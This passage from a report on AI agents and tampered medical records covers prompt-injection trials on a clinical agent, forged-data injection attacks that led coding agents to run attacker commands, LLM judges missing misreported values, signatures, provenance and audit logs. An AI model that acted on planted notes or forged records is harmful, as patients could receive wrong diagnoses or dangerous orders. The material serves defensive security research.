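Both designs ran on five small models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Across 800 reports without attacks, half under each design, the new design raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.5%. The typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. The cost rose by at most 20%, except for GPT-4.1-nano's Covid-19 reports, where it rose by 51%.

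Kearns then ran 500 attack trials. Some planted text in the reference X-ray records that the agent looked up, and the new design cut their success rate from 31% to 10%. Others planted text in the free-text fields that describe the patient's visit, and their success rate fell from 42% to 25%. A third group changed the user's requests on their way to the server. These attacks worked 59% of the time on the original design, and Kearns did not run them on the new one because its prompts no longer used that data.

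The results varied much more with what the attacker wanted:

| Aim of the attack | Trials per design | Success on the original | Success on the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through reference material | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through visit fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
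| Replace the report with other content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

Kearns counts revealing data, misusing tools and replacing the report as aims outside the task. Attacks with any of these aims succeeded 21.7% of the time on the original design and 2.5% on the new one, which never disclosed a patient's record. But 35 attacks still worked on the new design, and 32 of them changed the reported diagnosis or its probability.

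The new design produces this pattern because it restricts what the agents can access but doesn't keep them from accepting false notes as true. It stopped seven attempts at tool misuse that had succeeded against the original design. In six of them, the model still tried to make the planted call, and the policy file blocked it. The agent that writes the report is supposed to read the notes and state a diagnosis, so a convincing false note can change the diagnosis without the use of a forbidden tool. Two of the planted passages, written as physicians' notes giving a specific probability of Covid-19, worked on every model under both designs.

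Reference material may have become less dangerous because it reached the writing agent only through the X-ray agent's structured output, while the visit notes still arrived as free text. Kearns offers this as a hypothesis because the software did not log how each agent handled the material.

Kearns did this small study alone, running each attack once per model, scoring the results and grouping them by aim after seeing them. The models were cheap, and Kearns did not test attackers who adapted to the new defences. The new design also changed many things at once. Of the 43 attacks that worked only on the original, the filter accounted for at most six and the policy file for another six, so least privilege does not explain the whole improvement. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but the gap between 2.5% and 73.3% is too wide for these weaknesses to explain easily.

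Kearns proposes keeping the most important values away from the language model. Ordinary software would copy Covid-Net's result into the finished report and flag any sentence that contradicted it. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only for values from a trustworthy tool. It would not help if someone had altered the X-ray itself, as Mirsky and colleagues did with CT scans.

### Approval by a doctor

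A hospital can also require a doctor's approval before an agent's order takes effect, and software can enforce this rule. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the planning model's program before it runs. In one of their examples, a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer. A hospital could similarly reject any program that places an order without asking a doctor first.

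#### Utah's review stages

Utah's two prescribing pilots start with a doctor approving every prscription and then loosen the review in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the stages for Doctronic's renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the stages for Nolla Health's software, which has issued new prescriptions for acne since October 2026.

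| Review by a doctor | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every case, but afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A sample, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Nolla's pilot lasts 12 months and covers only the services in its approved proposal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

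In April 2026, most members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused, partly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic was still in the first stage seven months after the partnership began.

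In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor did not approve one, a second doctor reviewed it. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

#### What the doctors can catch

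These figures are weak evidence about tampering, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient hides a side effect or another drug, the doctor sees the same false history as the software. The figures also don't measure how carefully the doctors read each case. The doctors asked for more information in the other 9% of cases, but nobody knows how many errors they missed. Experts can miss tampering even when they are looking for it, as the radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' experiment did.

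Doctronic's other safeguards are probably more useful against a forger. The patient has to verify their identity and photograph the label or the pill bottle. The software then checks the prescription with Surescripts, a US electronic prescribing network, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. Someone who edited the photograph to double their dose would also have to get past the Surescripts check.

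The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says "hard stops" prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. These limits should hold even if the model accepts a false dose of OxyContin, as the public chatbot did in Mindgard's test. Renewals within the limits can still do harm, because the approved list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding in a patient who should no longer take them.

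The last stage offers much less protection than the first. If doctors review a random 5% of renewals, a forger who obtains ten has only a 40% chance that a doctor will look at any of them. If doctors review 10%, the chance is 65%. The pharmacy may already have supplied the drug by the time a doctor looks. The earlier stages cover only the first 1,250 patients, most of whom are presumably honest, and an attacker could wait for those stages to end.

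### Approval by another model

A hospital could test its reviewers by adding known errors to the drafts and counting how many they catch. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) used this method with language models as the reviewers. The study started with 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up results and propose orders on a test server. Ghafouri made 416 copies of these runs, each with one error, and had six downloadable models judge every run.

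Judges given only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they were also given every action, the server's replies and the agent's reasoning, they flagged about 6% of the correct runs and 84% of the faulty ones. The table compares the share of each kind of error that the judges caught with the share caught by ordinary software that applied fixed rules.

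| Error | Average judge | Majority of the six judges | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 80% | 90% | 100% |
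| Value misreported | 49% | 35% | 70% |

The majority vote and the fixed rules missed different errors, and together they caught 97%. The judges were worst at noticing when the agent reported a value that differed from the record. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge mentioned the contradiction but approved the run anyway. Yu and colleagues had found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values, perhaps because it made the wrong number sound plausible.

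Medical training did not help either. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose model of the same size caught all nine. False alarms would also be a burden. If 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

All of these errors were the agent's own, and the records were accurate. The judges did best when they could compare the agent's work with the record, but that comparison is misleading if someone has falsified the record. An instruction planted in the forged referral letter could also mislead a judge that reads it. Even if the letter contains no such instruction, an agent that finds a kidney function of 82 and orders the scan with dye has chosen the right patient, checked the relevant result and followed the usual rule. A judge with the same letter would have no reason to object, and the fixed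 rules or a doctor who looked only at the chart probably wouldn't stop the order either.

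## Proving where a record came from

The clinic could place more trust in the kidney result in the man's referral letter if it came with proof that the laboratory had reported it and that nobody had changed it since. Ordinary software can check this proof without relying on a language model's judgement, but it cannot show that the laboratory's result was correct.

### Integrity, authenticity and truth

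A record has integrity if its content has not changed since a given moment, such as when a doctor signed it. It has authenticity if it comes from the person or organisation it names. Shipman's entries about Winifred Mellor's chest pain were false, but they had both properties once he had saved them, because he wrote them as her doctor and nobody altered them afterwards.

A record can be accurate and still lack proof of where it came from. If a patient correctly lists her allergies on paper, a hospital that receives a scan of the list cannot confirm who wrote it or whether anyone has changed it.

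Provenance is broader than either property. It covers who created a piece of content, when, from what sources, and who has changed it since. A forger can invent this information too, so it needs protection of its own.

### How a digital signature works

A hash is a number that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can change the file and compute a new hash.

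A digital signature solves this with a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. A laboratory could sign the man's kidney result like this:

1. The laboratory's software computes a hash of the result.
2. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and sends the result and the signature together.
3. The clinic's software computes its own hash of the result it received.
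4. It uses the laboratory's public key to check the signature against that hash.

If they match, the result has not changed since someone with the laboratory's private key signed it. The clinic also has to know that the public key belongs to the laboratory. For this it can rely on a certificate, in which an organisation the clinic trusts vouches that the key is the laboratory's.

#### An example with small numbers

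A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows the arithmetic. In this example, the hash of a two-digit result is the first digit plus three times the second, so the hash of 28 is 2 + 24 = 26.

To sign, the laboratory raises the hash to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder as the signature. For a hash of 26, the signature is 5. To verify the signature, the clinic cubes it, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Since 5³ = 125, the remainder is 26, which matches the hash.

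Suppose a forger changes one digit, so that 28 becomes 68. The new hash is 6 + 24 = 30, but the signature still gives 26, so verification fails. Swapping the digits to make 82 also fails, because the hash of 82 is 14. The forger would need a signature that gives 14, and computing one requires the private key.

In this toy version, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

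Finally, suppose the family doctor writes 82 in the letter and signs it. The doctor's keys are the same as the laboratory's here, to keep the numbers simple. The hash is 14 and the signature is 20. The clinic computes 20³ = 8,000, gets a remainder of 14 and accepts the letter.

| Version | Result | Hash of the result | Hash from the signature | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True result, signed | 28 | 26 | 26 | Passes |
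| One digit changed after signing | 68 | 30 | 26 | Fails |
| Digits swapped after signing | 82 | 14 | 26 | Fails |
| False result, signed by its author | 82 | 14 | 14 | Passes |

The clinic is therefore better off with the laboratory's own signed result than with a doctor's signed copy of it. Similarly, if someone at the practice hides instructions in white text before the doctor signs the letter, the instructions pass verification with the rest of it.

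### The tools available

#### FHIR Provenance

HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, defines a type of entry called Provenance, which records who created or changed another entry. HL7's *Resource Provenance* requires each Provenance entry to identify the entry it describes and at least one person, organisation or device responsible. Everything else is optional, including the time, the source material and a digital signature.

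The application that creates an entry normally prepares its Provenance too, so without a signature, a forger who can create a false entry may also be able to give it a false origin. Servers may also ignore provenance sent in a request header, although HL7 recommends that servers that support provenance process it.

American guidance asks for only part of a record's history. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* focuses on the "last hop", meaning the last organisation to make a meaningful clinical update and the system that passed the data on. It covers the time, the entry, the author, the author's organisation, the sender and the sender's organisation. The people who agreed on this accepted that someone might need the full history, but did not think it mattered to the immediate reader. HL7's *Consolidated CDA (C-CDA)* takes the same approach to clinical documents.

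The whole chain matters more when someone may have tampered with the record. If a letter passes through two hospitals on its way to a third, the third may be unable to tell that the first ever handled it. If an agent at the first hospital rewrote the letter as a summary, the first hospital may appear as the author.

An agent also needs a way to look this information up, and none of the search tools in PhysicianBench covers Provenance entries. Some of the information may be in the ordinary fields of an entry, where HL7's *US Quality Core Implementation Guide* records individual authors, but the agent sees those fields only if its tools return them.

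#### SMART Health Cards

A SMART Health Card is signed medical data that a patient keeps as a file or a QR code. Its designers started with Covid-19 vaccinations and test results. Boston Children's Hospital's *Protocol* has an issuer, such as a laboratory or pharmacy, sign the card with its private key and publish the public key on the web. The man with chest pain could bring his kidney result to the heart clinic on such a card, and the clinic would not have to trust him or his family doctor to copy it correctly.

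Cards in QR form leave out several kinds of descriptive text and use codes instead, which leaves less room for a hidden instruction. They also hold little data. According to HL7's *SMART Health Cards and Links IG*, a single QR code of the standard size holds at most 1,195 characters of signed data, enough for a laboratory result but not for a long letter.

Anyone can issue a card, and each recipient decides which issuers to trust. HL7 compares a card to a paper record on official letterhead. The card proves who issued the record, but not that the person presenting it is the patient. A laboratory that tested Lind Weaver's impostor could have issued a valid card in Weaver's name.

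#### Signatures in medical images

DICOM, the standard for medical images, has included digital signatures since 2001. Under DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), software hashes the chosen parts of an image file, encrypts the hash with a private RSA key and attaches a certificate. The basic method does not specify which parts to sign, so a signature could cover the picture but not the text fields around it, and a recipient has to check what it covers.

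Image systems often make harmless changes to a file's format, such as trimming padding, that can break a signature. A system can avoid this by following DICOM's rules for keeping every value bit for bit. Under another set of DICOM rules, the system must remove any signature that may have become invalid and sign the parts it was able to verify. The next recipient then has to trust the system that forwarded the image, because the scanner's signature may be gone.

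The methods are also ageing. The 2026 edition still permits MD5, a hash method that its inventors advise against using. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes adding newer methods and retiring SHA-1, another old hash.

#### Content Credentials

Content Credentials, which follow a standard called C2PA, similarly attach a signed account of how someone made and edited a photograph, video or other media file. A credential from a phone's camera could help a prescribing service such as Doctronic detect an edited photograph of a pill bottle. It would not show that the label in an unedited photograph was forged, and a screenshot of a photograph usually lacks the original's credential.

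### How much exchanged data carries proof

Nobody seems to have published what share of exchanged medical records carried a signature or a detailed Provenance entry in 2026. The indirect evidence suggests that signatures are uncommon.

*Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) found that very few scanners could add digital signatures to images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for signatures when most of their other devices did not support them, so manufacturers had little incentive to offer them. A small computer placed between a scanner and the archive can add signatures, but it cannot protect an image altered before reaching that computer. The review is six years old, so more scanners may support signatures now.

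DataSpring's *Engaging with HL7 FHIR* (2026) reports that only 12% of the organisations it covers planned to exchange clinical attachments or other medical documentation through FHIR, compared with 46% for prior authorization. These figures describe plans rather than actual exchanges, and signed documents can also be sent without FHIR. Still, they suggest that many documents will continue to travel by routes that cannot carry a FHIR Provenance entry.

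*The Status of Data Management Practices Across German Medical Data Integration Centers*, a 2023 study, reported that German university hospitals had no consistent practice for recording provenance. *Traceable Research Data Sharing in a German Medical Data Integration Center*, also from 2023, used FHIR Provenance to trace every data element, but only on dummy data.

Record exchange is growing quickly. More than a billion records had passed through TEFCA by June 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS announces new oversight measures for TEFCA, touts 1B health records exchanged*. Many probably name an author or a sender, since US guidance asks for this, but a name in a data field is much weaker evidence of origin than a signature.

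### How a signed letter loses its proof

Suppose the family doctor signs the referral letter electronically, with the wrong kidney result already in it. The proof could disappear, and a more misleading one replace it, in six steps:

1. The doctor's software attaches a signature that covers the exact file.
2. The practice faxes the letter. The clinic receives a picture of the pages without the digital signature. The doctor's handwritten signature may still be visible, but anyone can copy that.
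3. Text-recognition software turns the picture into text. If it misreads a digit, the clinic has no signed file to compare it with.
4. The clinic's agent writes a summary that gives the kidney function as 82 and omits that the number came from an outside letter.
5. The cardiologist pastes the summary into a note and signs it electronically.
6. Another hospital requests the note, and its software confirms that the cardiologist signed it.

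The false result now has better proof of origin than when the fax arrived, because it carries a genuine signature from a cardiologist who never checked the number.

*Provenance Data Management in Health Information Systems*, a 2023 review, identifies tracing data through repeated transformations as one of the main problems in the field. Tracing is easier with structured data. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (2026) describes a system for cancer patients' laboratory data in which each record includes a description of every change and the previous value, so an analyst can reverse the change. Nobody can reconstruct a letter from its summary, so the clinic has to keep the original letter.

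To keep a source label on each sentence an agent uses, the clinic's software would have to store the original file with any signature, divide the extracted text into passages, and give each passage an identifier that leads back to the original. The model would cite these identifiers in its summary, and ordinary software would look up the matching labels. The model should not write the labels itself, because it could copy a false one from the letter.

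A citation can also point to the wrong passage, so a person or program has to check that the cited passage supports the sentence. If a sentence combines the laboratory's data with a claim from a fax, its label should reflect the fax, the less reliable of the two. The label also has to stay with the sentence when a clinician copies it into another note, and ordinary copying and pasting may remove the label.

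FHIR supports parts of this. Its Provenance resource can refer to a single element within an entry, and HL7 describes how conversion software can record its own role and link to the original content. Keeping the original is optional, however. When an author's name arrives only as free text, HL7 sensibly requires the recipient to record which organisation sent it, since a typed name is very weak evidence of who wrote the entry.

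### When an attacker forges the source label

A label that remains intact through all these steps can still mislead a model that reads it as text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which planted text imitates information that the agent's own software is supposed to supply.

For example, an email system fills in the sender's address, but the sender controls the body. An attacker can write a body that imitates the layout in which the agent receives emails, so that part of it appears to the model as a second email from someone else. The text does not have to contain a command. The agent continues with the task its user requested, but relies on false information about who wrote what.

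An ordinary program avoids this mistake because it follows exact rules about which punctuation separates fields. A language model interprets the layout more loosely. Choi and colleagues found that the attack worked even when the planted text used the wrong punctuation. They tested six models from the second half of 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On data in JSON, a format that FHIR also uses, the models returned the attacker's information in 31–43% of attempts. The rate fell to 12–20% when the planted text imitated only fragments of an entry rather than a complete one.

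#### Attacks on real products

The attack also worked on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to apply a fix from a software project's maintainer. The attacker had posted a comment made to look like a second one from the maintainer, and the agent ran the attacker's command. The agents asked for the user's approval first, but they said the maintainer had recommended the command, so the approval step gave little protection.

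In another demonstration, the planted text imitated the record of an earlier tool call and its result. The agent concluded it had already reviewed some code, and accepted malicious code it had never read. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems Choi and colleagues reported.

The researchers did not test medical agents, but a referral letter could include text that imitates a search result from the laboratory's system and gives a kidney function of 82. An agent that mistook this text for a real result would proceed as if it had already checked the value. It might also tell the cardiologist that the laboratory's data confirmed the letter.

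#### What the defences cost

Choi and colleagues then ran 108 of these attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2, in a modified version of the AgentDojo benchmark. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary planted commands on the same agent. The agent's resistance to commands therefore gave it almost no protection against forged data.

PromptGuard 2, the filter that stopped every command in the George Mason tests, detected none of the 108 attacks. A second model, which checked whether the agent was still doing the user's task, flagged 14 of them but gave the right reason only once. It had little to detect because the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

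| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Adding random codes to the real field names, such as a suffix on the sender field, makes them hard to imitate because the attacker can't predict the codes. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. In a clinic, that could be an invented drug order among the real ones.

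CaMeL, which separates planning from reading, tracks outside the model where data came from. Its normal mode let 23.1% of the attacks through. The origin labels disappeared when the reading model extracted a value from a document, which Choi and colleagues reported to CaMeL's developers as a bug. Strict mode also tracks when outside data influences which action the program takes. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks.

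These tasks were not medical, and newer models may be harder to fool. A hospital could also write rules that suit its own tasks better. But the fall from 86.5% to 36.5% is large enough that a hospital should measure the loss before relying on strict tracking.

An attacker can also use the label that names a record's source. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who controls only the text field that names a data source, perhaps by registering a source. If an exchange network let members choose their own display names, a sham clinic could try to put an instruction in its name.

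### Does proof of origin solve the problem?

If every genuine document were signed and agents ignored any without a valid signature, a forger could no longer invent a cardiologist or change a laboratory result in transit. That would be a real improvement, but most of the documented frauds used neither method.

| Case | Would checking signatures have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Health Care Solutions Network's invented treatment | No, if the staff had signed the false notes |
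| Kaiser's alleged late diagnoses | No, the doctors signed the addenda |
| Shipman's backdated symptoms | Not the false symptoms; a trusted timestamp could have exposed the dates |
| Lind Weaver's mixed chart | No, real staff recorded a real patient under the wrong name |
| Worthless documents alleged in Epic v. Health Gorilla | Probably not, if the network had accepted the sender |
| Practice Fusion's paid alerts | No, the vendor itself supplied them |
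| Altered laboratory messages | Yes, if the laboratory equipment had signed them |
| Altered CT scans | Yes, if the scanner had signed them |

The two clear successes are both research demonstrations. Signatures could still discourage some fraud by insiders, because an author who has signed a false note will find it harder to blame someone else. This lowers the attacker's expected gain by raising the chance of being caught, but it doesn't make the false note any less convincing.

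#### Sham organisations

A signature is only as reliable as the process for deciding whose signatures to accept. If a sham clinic gets past an exchange network's vetting, as Epic alleges some did, it can sign worthless documents with a valid key. The documents will pass every check of integrity and authenticity, because they do come from the clinic.

Better vetting would help. In June 2026, the federal office responsible for health IT hired a contractor to support audits, reviews and compliance checks on TEFCA, Fierce Healthcare reported. These audits may find organisations that do not treat patients, but a document could reach a chart long before an auditor checks its sender.

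#### Stolen credentials

Someone with a doctor's stolen log-in can write a false note in the hospital's system. If the hospital automatically signs the records it sends out, the note gets a valid signature without the forger needing the private key.

A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign records anywhere. For SMART Health Cards, the issuer must then withdraw the matching public key, and recipients will reject every card signed with it. HL7 notes that this invalidates genuine cards too, so patients need new ones. It also warns that any employee with access to the key can issue false cards, and recommends logging who issued each card.

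#### True documents without signatures

Many honest patients will arrive with unsigned records, such as a fax from a small practice, a discharge letter from abroad or a list of drugs written by a relative. An agent that ignored all of these could miss a serious allergy. This would most affect patients whose doctors have the oldest software.

Accepting unsigned documents gives a forger an easy way around signature checks. Eichelberg and colleagues explain that where signed and unsigned images circulate together, an attacker can alter a signed image and remove its signature. The result looks like any other unsigned image, so the recipient has no reason to suspect tampering unless it knows that the scanner always signs its images.

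### Matching the agent's authority to the proof

A hospital can let the agent read every document but limit the actions it may take based on each one, depending on how well the document's origin is proven. Ordinary software would check the proof and enforce the limit, so the model could not rely on a fax for an action that requires stronger proof.

For the man's scan, the rules might look like this:

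| Source of the kidney result | What the agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Signed by a laboratory on the hospital's approved list | Draft an order for the scan with dye |
| Sent unsigned by a known member of an exchange network | Report the result with the sender's name, and ask a doctor before drafting the order |
| Faxed or uploaded without proof | Report the result as unconfirmed, and suggest a signed copy or a new blood test |

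This arrangement would keep the forged letter from leading directly to a scan with dye, even if the model treated the letter as true. It would not stop a dishonest laboratory, and a doctor would still have to approve the order.

The rules could also treat warnings differently from reassurances. An unsigned letter that gives the kidney function as 28 could pause the order, but one that gives it as 82 could not be used to approve it. A true warning would still protect a patient whose doctor cannot sign documents. But a forger could delay someone's treatment with a false warning, so a doctor would need to be able to resolve it quickly, for example by ordering a new blood test.

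Strict rules for every action would probably make the agent much less useful, as they did in the tests of CaMeL. A hospital could apply them only to the few actions where a false document would do the most harm, such as prescribing an opioid, raising the dose of a blood thinner or ordering contrast dye for a patient who may have weak kidneys.

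## Audit trails when agents read and write records

If a tampered letter leads to the wrong scan, the heart clinic will want to know how that happened and which other charts the letter affected. To find out, it needs a good audit trail, a log of who or what viewed, created or changed record content, and when.

An audit trail records events in one system, whereas provenance travels with the content. The letter's provenance might name the family doctor as its author and go with the letter to the next hospital. The clinic's audit trail would stay at the clinic and show that a clerk filed the letter at 9:05 and the agent opened it at 9:20.

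In FHIR, a log entry is called an AuditEvent. The system that handles a request usually creates the entry, so someone who forges a letter's origin normally can't change the clinic's log of when the letter arrived. But a letter that passes through three hospitals leaves entries in three separate logs, and an investigator needs all of them.

### Altered charts in malpractice cases

The simplest way to expose an altered chart is to compare the date on an entry with the time someone typed it, as the police did with Shipman's notes. Lawyers can do the same in a malpractice case. Suppose a note dated Monday records that the doctor told a patient to go to hospital if her pain got worse, but the log shows that the doctor added this sentence on Thursday, the day after the patient died. The doctor may have given the warning on Monday, but will have to explain the delay in recording it. A log can also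 show that nobody opened a test result until after the patient went home.

The patient's lawyers first have to obtain the log. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to disclose its audit trail for the period just after a patient's surgery, after the trial judge had refused to order it. The appeals court considered the log likely to lead to information about the patient's care after the operation, but it did not decide whether anyone had altered the chart.

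Some logs record that a note was edited but don't keep the old wording, so lawyers may also need earlier versions of the note.

### The eClinicalWorks settlement

An audit log is useful only if the software records events correctly. In May 2017, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest US vendors of record software, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that the company had misrepresented its product. The government alleged that the software "did not accurately record user actions in an audit log", according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. The software also allegedly failed, in some situations, to record imaging orders reliably or to check for drug interactions.

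The government said the company hid such faults from the body that certified its software. To be certified, the software had to be able to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. The company allegedly typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the program instead.

The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued eClinicalWorks. He received about $30 million of the settlement, and the company also had to accept five years of outside oversight of its software quality. The claims remained allegations, with no finding of liability.

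The Justice Department did not mention anyone using the faulty log to hide tampering. Still, a log that misses actions or records them wrongly could lead investigators to clear a guilty employee or blame an innocent one. A hospital can check for this by making known changes to a dummy chart and seeing whether they all appear in the log.

### What the rules require

#### HIPAA

In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to most providers and insurers and to contractors that handle patient data for them. Its audit standard requires them to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient information. They must also review their activity records regularly. The integrity standard requires them to protect patient information in those systems from improper alteration or destruction. The rule doesn't list the events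 to log, so an organisation could comply without recording which passages an agent read.

In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule that would require more detailed logging, including real-time monitoring. Some of the proposed technical requirements are vague. For example, passwords would have to follow "current authoritative source recommendations", but the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) points out that the proposal does not name the sources.

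The stricter version is still a proposal. In July 2026, HHS reclassified it as a "long-term action" and moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) stresses that such dates are estimates and that the existing rule applies in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS has not given up on the changes.

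#### Certification of record software

HIPAA regulates the organisations that use record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a voluntary certification programme for the software itself. Vendors have a strong reason to take part because providers need certified software for some Medicare payment programmes.

One certification criterion covers "auditable events and tamper-resistance". The software must log actions on patient data by default, and must not be able to change, overwrite or delete what it has logged. It must also be able to detect whether someone has altered the log. A second criterion requires the software to produce audit reports that users can sort.

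ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists both criteria among the 34 of the programme's 60 that ONC proposed removing in December 2025. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* called the removal of the privacy and security criteria a notable shift because those criteria had served as a baseline check for features such as encryption and audit logging.

The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, cut only 14 criteria and revised seven. It kept the privacy and security requirements, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Most commenters had opposed removing them. Gayed (2026) told investors in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* that providers feared vendors would drop the features to save money and leave hospitals to check for them. Small and rural providers worried most because they have the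 least power to demand such features in a contract. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

The rule removed a requirement for vendors to show clinicians how predictive AI tools were trained and tested, along with certification checks on how vendors manage those tools' risks. Pennic describes this as the most closely watched change. The change doesn't affect the logging of actions, but it leaves hospitals to ask vendors for more of this information themselves.

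In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants future requirements for the FHIR connections used by outside software to "move beyond read-only interactions". It also mentions the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to data and tools. If more agents can write in charts, hospitals will need better logs of what they write and why.

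#### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, adopted in 2025, is more specific about logging. Record software covered by the regulation must include a logging component that records at least the following for each access or group of accesses:

- the health care provider and the individual who accessed the data
- the categories of data
- the date and time
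- the origin of the data

Patients will have a right to see who accessed their data, for at least three years after each access. Under the regulation, these duties begin in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for images, test results and discharge reports.

The origin of the data would help an investigator find a planted letter. But a log that met only these minimum requirements could show that a cardiologist accessed "laboratory results" at 9:20 without showing which result was read or that an agent read it.

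### How a chained log exposes a deletion

Someone who tampers with a chart may also try to remove the evidence from the log. A chained log makes this harder because each entry includes the hash of the one before it.

Suppose the clinic's log has three entries about the man's kidney result. To compute a simplified hash for each entry, the software adds the hour, the kidney result and twice the previous entry's hash, then keeps the last two digits of the sum. A real hash would cover everything in the entry, including the user's name.

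| Entry | Hour | Event | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | A nurse enters 28 | 0 | 9 + 28 + 0 = 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 14 | A clerk changes it to 82 | 37 | 14 + 82 + 74 = 170 | 70 |
| 3 | 16 | The agent reads 82 | 70 | 16 + 82 + 140 = 238 | 38 |

If the clerk finds a way to delete entry 2, entry 3 still records 70 as the hash of the entry before it. That entry is now entry 1, whose hash is 37. The mismatch shows that an entry is missing, but not what it contained.

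An administrator who controls the whole log can repair the chain. After deleting entry 2, the administrator changes the previous hash in entry 3 from 70 to 37 and recalculates entry 3's hash: 16 + 82 + 74 = 172, which gives 72. The two remaining entries now form a valid chain. The administrator could instead delete only entry 3, which would also leave a valid chain of two.

To prevent this, the clinic can send the latest hash to an outside organisation that the administrator cannot influence. If that organisation received 38 at five o'clock, a log with 72 or 70 at that point must have changed. The administrator could still alter entries made since the last hash went out, so the clinic should send it often. The chain protects the entries that the software made, but cannot show that the software recorded every event. An administrator who switched off logging before changing the chart would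 leave no entry to delete.

### What to log for an agent

An ordinary log might show that a user opened a chart at 9:20 and signed an order at 9:31. That is often enough when the user is a person, who can explain the decision later. To investigate an agent, the clinic needs to know exactly what text the model received and what the software did next.

- **The exact version of each document.** Someone may have edited or replaced the letter since the agent read it. The log can store a hash of the file, as long as the clinic also keeps the file.
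- **The retrieved passages.** If the kidney result was not among them, the agent had no chance to notice it. Saved preferences and other memory entries count too.
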